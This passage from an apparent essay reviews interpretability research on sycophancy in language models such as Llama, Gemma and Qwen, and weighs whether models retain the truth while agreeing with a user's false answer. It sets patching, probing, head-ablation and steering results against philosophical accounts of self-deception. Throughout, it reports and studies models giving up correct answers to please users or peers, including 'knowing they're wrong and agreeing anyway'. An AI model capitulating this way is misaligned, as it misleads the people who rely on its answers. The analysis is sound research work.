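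Wang and colleagues patched activations in both directions. In Llama, inserting activations from plain runs into runs with an opinion cut sycophancy by 36 per cent, and the reverse raised it to 47 per cent. They conclude that late-layer representations cause sycophancy. But they patched layer 32, which is Llama's last. After that layer, the model only converts activations into token probabilities, so the patch amounts to replacing one run's output with the other's. We would expect such a replacement to produce a figure of about 47 per cent, since Llama agreed with users 46 to 49 per cent of the time in the experiments on expertise. The same objection applies to Qwen, where they patched layer 27 of 28.

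Kumarappan and Mujoo learned more from the method by patching a range of layers. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 400 humanities questions that it had answered confidently, this time with three other AI models all arguing for the same wrong answer. The pressure lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.764.

| Layer patched | Rise in probability of the correct answer | Share of the gap restored |
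|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | None detectable | 0% |
| 14 | 0.289 | 38% |
| 16 | 0.668 | 87% |
| 18 or later | About 0.74 | About 97% |

By layer 18, nearly all the information about the pressure that affected the answer had reached the last token. In the logit lens, the wrong answer first moved ahead at a similar point, layer 17. Mistral 7B showed almost the same pattern.

The researchers also patched the attention heads and the feed-forward blocks separately. At layer 17, plain attention outputs raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.547, while plain feed-forward outputs lowered it by 0.012, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The pressure therefore seems to work by changing what the attention heads bring to the last token, and not through the feed-forward blocks. (Interventions on individual heads, which can test this more directly, bear on truth steering.)

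The evidence is thinner for a single insistent user than for three agreeing models. On questions that need calculation, the takeover appeared at layer 16 under the lens, and patching, tested on 50 of these questions, had its largest effect at layer 18, as it did with the three models. On humanities questions, the takeover appeared at layer 27 under the lens. This later figure may come from averaging, because Llama agreed with the user on fewer than half of those questions and the average also includes the rest.

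### What a patch brings with it

By layer 18 of the plain run, the last token already encodes that run's answer, "D". Copying its activations into the pressured run supplies that letter, and this would work just as well if the pressured run contained no trace of Canberra. Restoring 97 per cent of the gap therefore doesn't show that the truth was intact in the pressured run.

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on questions in science, medicine and engineering. To make sure that a model knew an answer, they kept a question only if the model still chose the right option after they swapped its letter, and then its text, with those of each wrong option. They compared the plain run with one in which the user named a wrong answer, and with another in which the user gave no opinion but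 two of the option letters were swapped. In the Canberra question, this swap would make Canberra A and Sydney D.

With the letters swapped, the model correctly answers "A". Patching in activations from the original plain run at layer 17 or later in Llama changes the answer to "D", which now stands for Sydney, the wrong city. The patch transfers the letter from the plain run whether or not it is still correct.

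The swapped run also serves as a control for when a model selects any answer at all. Patching had almost no effect on the swapped run before layer 17, but when the user had given an opinion, patching began to have an effect at about layer 12. Chen and colleagues infer that the opinion reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and then biases what it retrieves. When they moved this early signal into an unrelated question, it raised the probability of the original user's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as signals from the later layers did. So the early signal seems to work mainly as a pointer to one of the options in its own prompt, and the model retrieves the option itself later.

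A preference for the correct answer never forms because the user's opinion is already present when the model looks up the answer. In Mele's account, a wish can similarly determine which hypothesis a person tests, and so which evidence she finds. But the user's opinion could also guide the lookup if the model trusted his judgment.

Kumarappan and Mujoo found no effect as early as layer 12. The difference in pressure may explain this. The choice of measure may also explain it, since *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that this choice can change the results of patching. Chen's group measured logits, while Kumarappan and Mujoo measured probabilities. For example, if the logit of "D" minus that of "A" is 4 in the plain run, −4 under pressure and −2.5 after a patch, the patch closes 19 per cent of the gap in logits. If "D" and "A" are the only options,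 the probability of "D" is 98.2 per cent in the plain run, 1.8 per cent under pressure and 7.6 per cent after the patch, so the patch closes only 6 per cent of the gap in probability, which is easy to miss.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, ran what turns out to be another version of the same patch. They gave models medical exam questions followed by a hint that a person with a certain level of training, from a first-year student to a board-certified physician, favoured a particular wrong answer. For each question they subtracted the plain activations from those with the physician's hint, at the layer where the hinted answer took over, and added the difference to the plain run. This flipped 63 to 82 per cent of the answers that the hint itself had flipped. But adding the difference to the plain activations simply gives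 the hinted activations:

*h*_plain + (*h*_hint − *h*_plain) = *h*_hint

Adding the difference averaged over all questions flipped at most 7 per cent of answers. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the signal is specific to each question. A more mundane explanation is that the hints named different letters on different questions, so the parts of the signal that favoured A, B, C and D would have largely cancelled out in the average.

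The layer at which the false answer takes over doesn't show whether the model was deferring to evidence or trying to agree. In Llama, the false answer takes over at around layer 17 whether the opinion comes from a user, three agreeing models or a physician, and the correct answer emerges at around the same layer when nobody has offered an opinion. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) found a similar turning point on ordinary multiple-choice questions in another small model, OLMo 7B, where layer 24 fixed the letter and later layers carried it forward. A physician's view is also fairly good evidence about medicine, and Joswin's models gave in more often the more training the person had, as ordinary updating predicts.

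### Was the correct answer waiting underneath?

A model might output "Sydney" while Canberra remained a close second in its activations and could become the answer again if the pressure eased. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested for this with probes that read the letter of the correct answer. They trained one probe per layer on runs without pressure, then applied it unchanged to runs with pressure. In some conditions, accuracy at the last layer fell well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

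| Pressure on Llama 3.1 8B | Model gave in | Model held firm | Probe read the correct letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models' arguments, shown as a tool's output | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.75% |
| The same arguments, shown as Llama's own earlier replies | 97.75% | 2.25% | 1.5% |
| The same arguments, quoted by the user with the models' names | 75.75% | 24.25% | 18.75% |
| One insistent user | 44.0% | 56.0% | 35.5% |
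| Three unnamed, weakly argued opinions | 10.25% | 89.75% | 88.5% |

Kumarappan and Mujoo take scores below chance to mean that pressure has replaced the correct answer rather than blurred it. That seems right for the direction the probe reads. But the last two columns rise and fall together, so the probe's accuracy under pressure mostly tracks how often the model held firm. We would expect this from a probe that reads the answer the model is about to give, the confound described earlier for truth probes. For a single user, the probe's accuracy stayed above chance but below the rate at which the model held firm.

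Joswin and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a similar experiment. They split the questions by whether the physician's hint had changed the model's answer. In Gemma 2 9B, their probes identified the correct letter almost perfectly when the hint had not changed the answer. When it had, accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to about 5 per cent after layer 28. They conclude that the hint "actively erased" the correct answer. But a probe that detected only the answer the model was about to give would also score close to 100 per cent on the first group and close to zero on the second, because the researchers grouped the questions by the model's answer.

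The researchers tried to rule out that the information had moved elsewhere by adding non-linear probes, which can learn more complicated rules. These also failed, but the researchers had trained them only on plain runs too, so the same confound applies. New probes trained on pressured runs, with the hinted answer varied independently of the truth, would be a better test.

Kumarappan and Mujoo's other experiment gives more direct evidence, because it weakens the false answer and shows what replaces it. They used a sparse autoencoder to break down Llama's activations at layer 19 and found the 100 features that pressure had changed most. On 50 questions, they reset these features to their average values from plain runs. The table gives the changes in percentage points, relative to passing the activations through the autoencoder without resetting any features.

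| Features reset | Probability of the wrong answer pressed on the model | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that pressure had raised | −2.3 | +0.3 |
| Only those that pressure had lowered | −15.6 | +1.8 |
| Both | −21.9 | +3.5 |

Most of the effect came from features that pressure had made less active, many of which normally respond to humanities questions. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pressure mainly suppresses the model's ordinary processing and doesn't switch on a special mechanism for agreeing.

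The small gain for the correct answer is better evidence of whether the model retained the truth. Suppose Canberra had remained a clear second choice, with Sydney at 80 per cent, Canberra at 14 and the other two cities at 3 each. If Sydney lost 21.9 points and the other options gained in proportion to their existing shares, Canberra would gain about 15 points. In the experiment the correct answer gained 3.5 points, less than the 7.3 it would have gained from an equal split among the three remaining options. Most of the freed probability went to wrong answers that nobody had suggested.

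A second intervention had a similar result. The researchers averaged the difference between pressured and plain activations at layer 25 and subtracted a multiple of it from the pressured runs. The wrong answer lost 32.5 points and the correct one gained 10.5, almost exactly an equal share among the three other answers. If the correct answer had been a close second, it should have gained much more. "Suppressed" therefore means something different here than in Bach's account of self-deception, where the person keeps pushing away a thought that remains close at hand. In Llama, the processing that would have produced the correct answer seems to have been too weak to restore it.

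This is the best evidence in these studies that the correct answer was not still present in the model when it gave the false one, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers reset each feature to its average over many plain questions with different answers, which may make the activations look more like those of an ordinary humanities question without restoring the answer to this one. They also intervened at layers 19 and 25, after the model would normally have retrieved its answer, so the restored features may have come too late for the model to try retrieving it again.

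### The truth elsewhere in the prompt

The correct answer could be missing at the last token and still be present at an earlier one. Attention heads never read later tokens, so if the question and its options come before the pressure, the activations at those tokens are the same at every layer as in the plain run. Kumarappan and Mujoo ordered their prompts this way, as did Joswin's group. Anything the model encoded about Canberra while it processed option D is still there after the physician or the user has spoken, and attention heads at the last token can still read it. Joswin's claim of erasure can therefore hold only for the tokens after the hint.

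How much this matters depends on where the model works out the answer. It may mark Canberra as correct while it processes the options, or it may compare them only at the last token, in which case the earlier tokens contain only the information needed to work out the answer. Even a clear mark would be a weak form of truth retention if it did not affect what the model did next. Unlike Carlos's awareness that he will probably fail, a record at an earlier token that no attention head reads does not help keep the false answer in place.

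Wang's group put the opinion before the question, so it could also affect how the model processed the options. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied a similar arrangement in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, placing a passage that argued for a wrong answer before the options. In Llama, the passage worked mainly by changing which option a few attention heads read from. When the researchers restored only the most important head's attention pattern, the probability of the correct answer rose by 42 points, compared with 47 when they restored the head's whole output. The head had been copying from the wrong option, so the result leaves open whether the right option's representation still marked it as correct.

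Sun and colleagues found that, in all four models they tested, probes could still distinguish the correct option from the one the passage had argued for. But a probe could do this by detecting which option the passage supported, so the result does not establish that the models had retained the truth. Each question also had two wrong options that the passage did not argue for. A probe that distinguished the correct option from those two while the model was giving the false answer would be much better evidence that the model had retained the truth.

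## Testing whether the truth signal steers the false answer

Even if a model retains the truth while it answers "Sydney", the truth signal may not affect that answer. Truth steering predicts that removing the signal would make "Sydney" less likely. Several groups have run removal tests, although none set out to test theories of self-deception.

### How to remove a signal

Researchers usually begin with a set of attention heads that seem to carry the signal. They can zero a head, so that it adds nothing to the residual stream. They can also replace its output with its average over many prompts, which removes whatever depends on the current prompt. Both methods are blunt, because a single head can do several jobs, as Chen and colleagues point out, and zeroing it stops them all. Projection is narrower. It removes only the part of the activations *h* that lies along one direction *d*, scaled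 to length 1:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*d*)*d*

If a model's activations were just two numbers, 3 and 4, and the first encoded whether the user was wrong, projecting out that signal would change them to 0 and 4.

Damage to any part of a model can change its answers, so researchers also silence the same number of randomly chosen heads. This control can be too weak, because some heads write much larger numbers into the residual stream and so affect the output more, whatever information they carry. A stricter control silences other heads with output weights as large as those of the heads being tested. Researchers also need to ask the damaged model neutral questions. If it can no longer name Canberra as Australia's capital when nobody has mentioned Sydney, it may be agreeing with the user only because it has lost that fact.

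A test that removes a signal and finds no change is hard to interpret, because a model may carry the same information in several places. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) gave a Gemma 2 model personas that made it agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Adding the approval-seeking directions to a neutral run reproduced 98 per cent of that persona's effect. But removing each persona's directions from its own runs caused less than 7 per cent of the disruption caused by blanking the whole layer, after allowing for the effect of removing random directions. The model could therefore produce the approval-seeking behaviour without these directions, even though adding them was enough to produce it.

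### Heads that respond to false claims

Pandey looked for an error signal in twelve open models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights. In his sycophancy prompts, a user says what he believes the answer to a trivia question is and asks, "Am I correct?" Sometimes the user is right and sometimes wrong. In a second task, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. Pandey calls this task "factual lying", although nobody asks the model to lie. (A third task does instruct it to lie.)

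For each task, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output differed between false claims and true ones, then compared the top heads from the two lists. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same in both lists. Two random sets of 15 would share about one head on average (15 × 15 / 208 = 1.08). Across the twelve models, the median overlap was 67 per cent.

This ranking finds heads that respond to errors, but those heads may not affect the answer. Pandey therefore also used path patching, which copies activations along only one connection, such as from one head to a later head. In Gemma 2 2B, the connections that mattered for one task also mattered for the others, with correlations above 0.97. He found the same pattern in Phi-4, a 14-billion-weight model from a different developer.

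The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in many of the experiments on where the false answer takes over. When Pandey ranked heads by patching them one at a time, the two top-15 lists shared ten heads in Gemma 2 2B and eleven in Qwen2.5 1.5B, but only three in Llama, which is still more than the 0.2 expected by chance. In all three models, the patching ranking correlated only moderately (0.41 to 0.61) with the ranking by differences in output.

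Pandey then tested the models on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Many of the same heads ranked highest, but their outputs pointed in a different direction. The cosine similarity between the opinion direction and the sycophancy direction was below 0.14 in every model tested, whereas the average similarity between the heads' outputs for sycophancy and for false statements ranged from 0.43 to 0.81. Some of the probes could have been detecting only agreement or disagreement. This result helps with that problem, because a general signal for disagreement should have appeared in the opinion task too.

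The signal may still reflect more than whether a claim is true. Among the 100 sparse-autoencoder features that responded most to false claims in Llama's sycophancy task, 41 were also in the top 100 for judging statements true or false, and 24 were in the top 100 for judging whether film reviews were positive. In Gemma, one end of the shared direction promotes words such as "neither" and "none", and the other promotes "yup" and "agreed". Heads that write in this direction may be partly preparing the model's reply, so silencing them could raise agreement just by removing a push towards "no".

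### Silencing the error signal

When Pandey zeroed the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, the model's rate of agreement with false claims rose from 28 to 81 per cent. Its factual accuracy stayed near 70 per cent, so it had not simply lost its knowledge. The table shows how much silencing the shared heads shifted the logit for agreeing relative to the logit for disagreeing in six models. A positive number means the model became more likely to agree.

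| Model | Shared heads silenced | Effect of silencing them | Effect of silencing heads matched for size | Effect of silencing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | +3.91 | +0.61 | +0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 24 | +0.45 | +0.31 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25 | −1.64 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23 | +8.47 | +2.98 | +0.73 |
| Phi-4 | 16 | +0.99 | −0.56 | not given |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51 | +4.60 | +0.17 | +0.03 |

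The shift in Gemma multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 50. In Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B, the shared heads had a far larger effect than either control. In Mistral, heads matched for size had almost as large an effect as the shared heads, so the result there is weak.

The narrower method gave a similar result in the two largest models Pandey tried it on. Projecting out the sycophancy direction raised agreement with false claims by 10.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B and by 27 points, from 3.5 per cent, in Llama 3.3 70B.

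Pandey's results imply that the error signal in these models mostly works against the false answer, though Pandey does not draw this conclusion himself. Truth steering predicts the opposite. The results do fit truth retention, because a signal must be present to suppress agreement.

Pandey concludes that the heads that detect a false statement also drive sycophantic agreement. This rests partly on an experiment in which he silenced every attention head and then restored the ones involved in both. In Gemma 2 2B, restoring two heads returned sycophancy to its usual rate. But a model with two working heads out of 208 can hardly process the question, so a "yes" from it may not indicate agreement. Removing the shared heads from an otherwise intact model gives better evidence of what they normally do.

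Qwen3 8B is an exception that an intentionalist could cite. It agreed with every false claim in the test, and silencing its 25 shared heads cut agreement by 61 points, as we would expect if the truth signal steered the answer. The controls had almost no effect, so general damage can't explain the drop. However, projecting out the sycophancy direction left agreement at 100 per cent. Pandey attributes this to a ceiling, but a ceiling wouldn't prevent agreement from falling. The heads evidently help Qwen to agree, but perhaps through something other than the truth signal, such as information about the user's opinion. The projection result would be more convincing if Qwen's preference for agreeing had been less extreme, since a small drop in a very strong preference might not change any answers.

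A result from Mistral 7B also favours the intentionalist. Sycophancy fell by 14 per cent when Pandey projected out the direction that separates false statements from true ones. The drop is small, but it means the overall pattern has exceptions in two model families.

The intentionalist's best reply to the Gemma result is that removing the truth signal also removes evidence against the user's claim, an objection that applies to any removal test. In the same way, Carlos would be more confident of passing if he forgot his failed driving tests, even if his awareness of them led him to deceive himself.

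Silencing therefore can't completely rule out truth steering, but the reply is no evidence for it. To get that evidence, researchers would have to find a part of the model that carries the truth and pushes the answer away from it.

### Was the signal there when the model gave in?

Pandey's title claims that models know they're wrong and agree anyway, which is a stronger claim than that they contain an error signal. Supporting it requires showing that the signal is present on the trials where the model agreed.

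The sycophancy direction doesn't establish that, because it comes from comparing prompts in which the user is wrong with prompts in which the user is right. Gemma rejected 72 per cent of the false claims. If the error signal had a strength of 1 when Gemma rejected a false claim and 0 otherwise, it would average 0.72 for false claims and 0 for true ones. The heads would look like good error detectors even though the signal was missing every time Gemma agreed with a false claim. The problem is worse in Llama 3.3 70B, which rejected 96.5 per cent of false claims.

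Gemma may also have agreed with some false claims out of ignorance. If it gets about 30 per cent of factual questions wrong, those could include many of the 28 per cent on which it agreed with the user. After silencing, it agreed with 81 per cent of false claims, which must include many it knew enough to reject. Silencing therefore seems to have created blind agreement, which Pandey wants to rule out in the intact model.

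One of Pandey's appendices separates the trials by the model's answer. He applied the logit lens to three models to measure how strongly each layer favoured the correct reply, then calculated how much higher the average was when the model held firm than when it gave in. In Gemma 2 2B, this gap peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 of 26 and fell to 8.9 by the end. In Mistral 7B, it fell from 6.6 to 3.5. Pandey interprets the peak as the model settling on the correct reply and then overriding it. In Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was largest at the last layer, so even by his interpretation, that model did not override the correct reply in its middle layers.

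He can't infer an override from the gap. A gap of 20 could mean that the middle layers favoured the correct reply by 25 when the model held firm and by 5 when it gave in, which would fit an override. It could equally mean 15 and −5, in which case the model already favoured the false reply when it gave in. If the model had detected the error equally well in both kinds of trial, the gap should have been small in the middle layers and widened later. Instead it peaked in the middle layers, which suggests that the two kinds of trial had already diverged by then.

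A better comparison would use only trials in which the model agrees, and check whether the error signal is stronger when the user is wrong. Ying and colleagues made this kind of comparison with probes, but probes trained on ordinary truths did barely better than chance. "Registered-but-overridden" is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about Pandey's models, but his results mainly show that an error signal helps them resist.

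### What pushes the model towards the user's answer

If the error signal mostly reduces agreement, something else must be increasing it. Chen and colleagues found a small group of early attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that do this when the user names a wrong answer. On questions where the model had given in, replacing the output of four of these heads with their output from the plain run cut sycophancy from 100 to 13.5 per cent. Zeroing a single head raised accuracy under pressure by up to 44 points and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the effect was spread across more heads.

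These heads do more than copy a word from the prompt. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user described the answer instead of naming it, for example by writing "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of "hydrogen".

Probes could easily read the user's answer from these heads but found little trace of the correct one. The heads also act before the model has retrieved its own answer. Both findings count against truth steering in cases like the Canberra example. If the model used the truth to reach "Sydney", we would expect the heads that push it toward that answer to carry some information about Canberra.

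The same heads exist in the base version of Llama, but the ten strongest have less than half as much effect there as in the tuned version. The later heads that retrieve answers have almost the same influence in both versions. Training the model as an assistant therefore seems to amplify the influence of stated answers, as we would expect if it makes the model more likely to agree with the user. But the prompts in this comparison asserted the wrong answer without attributing it to the user, so the training may instead have made the model rely more on anything in its prompt.

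In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and objected to the correct answers in four ways: expressing simple doubt, citing an authority, expressing distress and appealing to what other people think. They then compared the activations from trials where the model gave in with those from trials where it held firm on the same question. This comparison, which is missing from Pandey's sycophancy direction, prevents their capitulation direction from merely separating hard questions from easy ones.

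In Qwen2.5 7B, the resulting direction predicted whether the model would give in on a given trial, with an AUROC of 0.78. Projecting it out cut the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers from 17.8 to 13.0 per cent, a drop of 4.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3). In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.71 and projecting the direction out had no detectable effect. In smaller models, the direction was too weak to meet the researchers' preset standard.

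Removing this direction made Qwen2.5 7B give in less, whereas removing Pandey's direction made large Llama models give in more. The results are compatible because Pandey's direction separates wrong users from right ones, while this one separates giving in from holding firm and so need not encode the truth at all. Each question received each type of objection only once, so the trials compared always differed in wording as well as outcome, and this direction may partly reflect the wording.

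### Bringing the correct answer back

Instead of removing a signal, Genadi and colleagues added one. They trained their probes for giving in on individual attention heads as well, then shifted the outputs of the most informative heads away from giving in:

*h*_steered = *h* + α · σ · *w*/‖*w*‖

Here *w*/‖*w*‖ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, σ sets the size of the shift and α its strength, which is negative when the aim is to reduce sycophancy. Steering along this direction raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy after the challenge from 42.6 to 53.6 per cent. Steering along random directions left it at 42.7, and a system prompt telling the model to stay truthful raised it to 48.1. Steering the feed-forward blocks made accuracy worse, even though probes there had been very accurate.

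Only part of this gain came from resisting the user. We can use the reported accuracies and flip rates to split the correct final answers into those the model had right from the start and those it corrected after the challenge. All figures are percentages of the questions.

| Model and steering | Correct before and after | Wrong at first, then correct | Total correct after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
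| Gemma 3 4B, none | 31.1 | 11.5 | 42.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, random | 27.5 | 15.2 | 42.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B, probe direction | 36.0 | 17.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, none | 25.0 | 12.2 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, random | 31.1 | 7.9 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, probe direction | 38.4 | 10.9 | 49.3 |

In Gemma, over half the gain came from questions that the model first got wrong, and its flip rate, the share of correct answers it abandoned, fell only from 40.7 to 34.4 per cent. The result is clearer in Llama, where the whole gain came from correct answers that the model kept. Llama's flip rate fell from 51.7 to 25.0 per cent, although random steering also lowered it to 42.7. The benefit was smaller on other sets of questions. On one science test, Gemma's flip rate barely fell, from 52.4 to 51.5 per cent.

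The recovered answers suggest that the model retained the truth, because the researchers used the same shift, a fixed list of numbers, for every question. The same numbers can't supply Canberra as the answer to one question and hydrogen as the answer to another. When a steered model gives the right answer, the information must come from the model or the conversation, so it was still available after the model gave in.

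Bach's phrase about the truth being close at hand fits the recovery well, but the recovery doesn't show that the truth was affecting the false answer. The steered model may just have repeated its correct first answer, which was still in the conversation, or recalled the fact again from its weights. Either would be enough to explain why steering works here when resetting features in Llama 3.1 8B restored so little of the correct answer. That reset came after the model would normally have retrieved its answer, whereas the steered models wrote out a full reply and had many chances to look back at the conversation.

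Genadi and colleagues also found that the 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's expression of doubt and the model's own apology, while the 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention across the whole conversation. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that early heads pick up persuasive keywords and redirect later heads towards the wrong option. In both cases, the user's words seem to draw the model's attention away from what supports the correct answer. This makes the model more like Mele's Beth, who lingers over the happy photographs, than like a person who keeps track of the truth in order to avoid it.

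Pandey and Genadi's group seem to disagree about how closely sycophancy is related to truth. Pandey reports that most of the top heads for the two overlap, whereas Genadi and colleagues found that only 32 per cent did. Genadi's group also found an average cosine of −0.22 between their sycophancy direction and a truthfulness direction. Pandey's cosines range from 0.43 to 0.81, but his comparison direction points towards falsehood. Reversing the truthfulness direction to match gives +0.22, which is still well below his range.

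Pandey attributes the remaining difference to prompt format, but the choice of comparison explains it better. He says his method used identical templates for the two tasks, yet one contains the question "Am I correct?" and the other uses a question about whether a statement is true or false. Both tasks compare false claims with true ones, so we should expect the same heads to respond. In Genadi's experiment, the user doubts a correct answer every time, and only the model's response varies. The heads that respond to an error can therefore differ from those that determine whether the model gives in.

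### When the user asks only "Are you sure?"

The best candidate for truth steering comes from challenges such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", which give the model no wrong answer to copy. Chen and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B relies on largely different heads for this kind of challenge than when the user names an answer, with only four of the ten most influential early heads in common.

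Some of the heads that mattered only for the open challenge carried the original correct answer after the user had objected. When the researchers replaced the output of these heads with what they had produced before the objection, the model moved back towards that answer. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads represent the correct answer in order to suppress it, as the intentionalist account requires.

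However, this evidence comes from patching and probes, and nobody has yet removed these heads to see whether the model then keeps its correct answer. A simpler possible explanation is that the heads suppress the model's previous answer, whether or not it is true, because a user who asks "Are you sure?" is inviting the model to change whatever it said before. The previous answer was correct in every trial, so these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

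The behaviour of similar models favours this explanation. In Aamir and Bin Adil's tests, Qwen2.5 7B responded to objections by replacing 18.3 per cent of its correct answers with wrong ones and 19.4 per cent of its wrong answers with correct ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 31.9 and 33.3 per cent. A model that was steering away from the truth should not correct its wrong answers so often. The smallest models lost correct answers three to five times as often as they corrected wrong ones, but they also had less of the knowledge needed to make corrections.

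An intentionalist could answer that a model's previous answer is usually the one it represents as true, so a model that avoids repeating itself often avoids the truth as well. Researchers could test this by challenging answers that the model had only guessed, or that someone else had written into the conversation as the model's own. If the heads suppressed those answers just as strongly, they would be tracking what the model had said. If the heads suppressed only answers that the model also gave reliably when nobody objected, and if zeroing the heads made the model keep its answer when challenged, that would be the first good evidence that a model uses its representation of the truth to avoid giving the true answer.

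## Checking whether the model accepts the false answer as it reasons

A model that used the truth to arrive at "Sydney" might still be deceiving only the user. The acceptance test is meant to rule this out by checking whether the model's later reasoning builds on the falsehood. For example, a follow-up question could ask whether Australia's capital is on the coast, since Sydney is and Canberra is well inland.

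Researchers would have to decide how much of the conversation to keep when they ask a follow-up question. Unlike a person, a model doesn't carry a new belief into the next conversation. It starts each one with the same weights, so in a new conversation it would place the capital inland, whatever it had accepted before. If researchers keep the whole conversation, the user's remark may produce another agreeable answer. A good compromise is to keep the model's answer and any written reasoning, delete the user's opinion, and have a new person with no view ask the follow-up question.

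To allow for answers that merely stay consistent with the model's earlier words, researchers could add two comparison conversations, one in which the prompt orders the model to lie and say "Sydney", and one in which an apparently reliable reference work gives Sydney as the capital. Let *s* be the share of runs in which the model places the capital on the coast after a sycophantic answer, *l* the share after an ordered lie, and *r* the share after reading the reference work. Then

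acceptance = (*s* − *l*) / (*r* − *l*)

If the shares are 50, 10 and 90 per cent, the acceptance score is 0.5. A score near 0 would suggest that the model relies on its sycophantic answer no more than on a lie, and a score near 1 that it relies on the answer as much as on something it read in a trusted source.

No published study seems to have run such a test on a sycophantic answer. The closest evidence comes from experiments that ask a model the same question again in private, and from studies of what models write when they reason their way to a suggested answer.

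### Asking again in private

In their experiment with a private grader, Shapira and colleagues changed the listener, and the user's claim shifted the models about as much as before. But the experiment repeated the original question and left the claim in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that the models would build on the false answer. The audience may matter more in other settings. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), most of the six models tested went along with a group more often when they answered by name or expected an evaluation.

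A better test of private acceptance comes from *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026). Ten copies of a model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, with up to three of them instructed to keep asserting the same false answer. After each round, each of the remaining copies answered the question in a separate call that the rest of the group never saw. With three instructed copies, 60.5 per cent of the others ended up giving the false answer in private, compared with 0.6 per cent with none.

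These copies might only have been summarising the discussion, so the researchers asked them again for their own view. The copies kept 86.4 per cent of their false answers and returned to the correct answer in 9.1 per cent of cases. Hiding which earlier messages were their own made no difference, so they were not just staying consistent with themselves. One copy wrote privately that a Dutch painter was born in Orchies "despite many sources incorrectly stating Amsterdam". It dismissed the evidence for the truth as a common mistake, much as Mele's rejected scholar dismisses the referees' objections as misunderstandings.

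Another result fits the kind of intentional self-deception in which the deceiver first believes the truth and then stops believing it. Huang and colleagues looked at copies that held the true answer and spoke first in a round, so that no other message could influence them between the private check and their own message. Of those that publicly endorsed the falsehood, 27.8 per cent held it privately by the end of the round, compared with 1.8 per cent of those that publicly corrected it. Stating the falsehood may have helped lead them to accept it. But the copies that endorsed it may already have been wavering, and Huang and colleagues say that only a controlled intervention could show a causal effect.

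The experiment falls short of the acceptance test in several ways. The private question was the same one the group had discussed, and the last five rounds of discussion were still in the prompt. The pressure came from other agents, and nobody checked whether a motive to agree was involved. The copies may therefore just have given too much weight to a repeated claim.

Researchers can also ask a model whether it would change its answer. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Qwen2 72B denied that the group had influenced it and stuck to its answer in 222 cases, and admitted the influence and changed its answer in only one. That could mean the model accepted the answer, but a model might equally stand by an answer it does not rely on anywhere else.

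Ni and Zou (*Silent Dissent*, 2026) looked inside the model for an unstated fact that the false answer depends on. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. It correctly answers "Madrid", then switches to "Rome" after three scripted peers give that answer. If it accepted Rome, it should now place the church in Italy. Ni and Zou looked for the unmentioned country, or in other questions a city or university, using a version of the logit lens that allows for the average effect of later layers. They measured how much more often that name ranked among the model's top 100 tokens than an unrelated name did.

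After the models gave in, the score for the original premise (Spain, in the example) was 0.85 in Qwen3.5 4B, 0.24 in Gemma 4 E4B, 0.22 in Qwen3.6 27B and 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B. So the first three still computed a step towards the true answer while giving the false one. Hiding Llama's earlier answer raised its score to 0.25, which means it also computed that step under this condition.

The premise behind the peers' answer also became more readable in models that gave in, but this is weak evidence of acceptance because most of the questions had answers that fit many premises. Questions about capitals were a better test, because Rome implies Italy, but only Qwen3.6 27B gave in on these. In its 14 cases, the false premise was hardly more readable than when a peer had merely mentioned the wrong answer. Ni and Zou therefore don't claim that the models worked out what the false answer implied. The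 sample is tiny, but it gives no sign that the falsehood affected anything beyond the answer itself.

### Reasoning towards a hinted answer

We can also look for acceptance in models that reason in writing before they answer, because each step can build on the one before. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied what happens when a prompt hints at an answer. They gave Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B multiple-choice questions, both without a hint and with a hint for each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer written into the conversation as the model's own, or a tag in the prompt's formatting that marked one option as correct. They then sorted the responses as follows.

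| Category | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | Another option | The hinted option |
| Aligned | The hinted option | The hinted option |
| Resistant | Another option | The same as without the hint |

"Motivated" is used more broadly here than in the philosophy of self-deception. It covers any switch to the hinted option, even from a wrong answer to the right one. Some of these switches could be ordinary updating, since an expert's opinion is also evidence. Others follow a formatting tag, which doesn't reflect anyone's wishes. We would need to show that the category passes the motive test before comparing it with Allison's wish.

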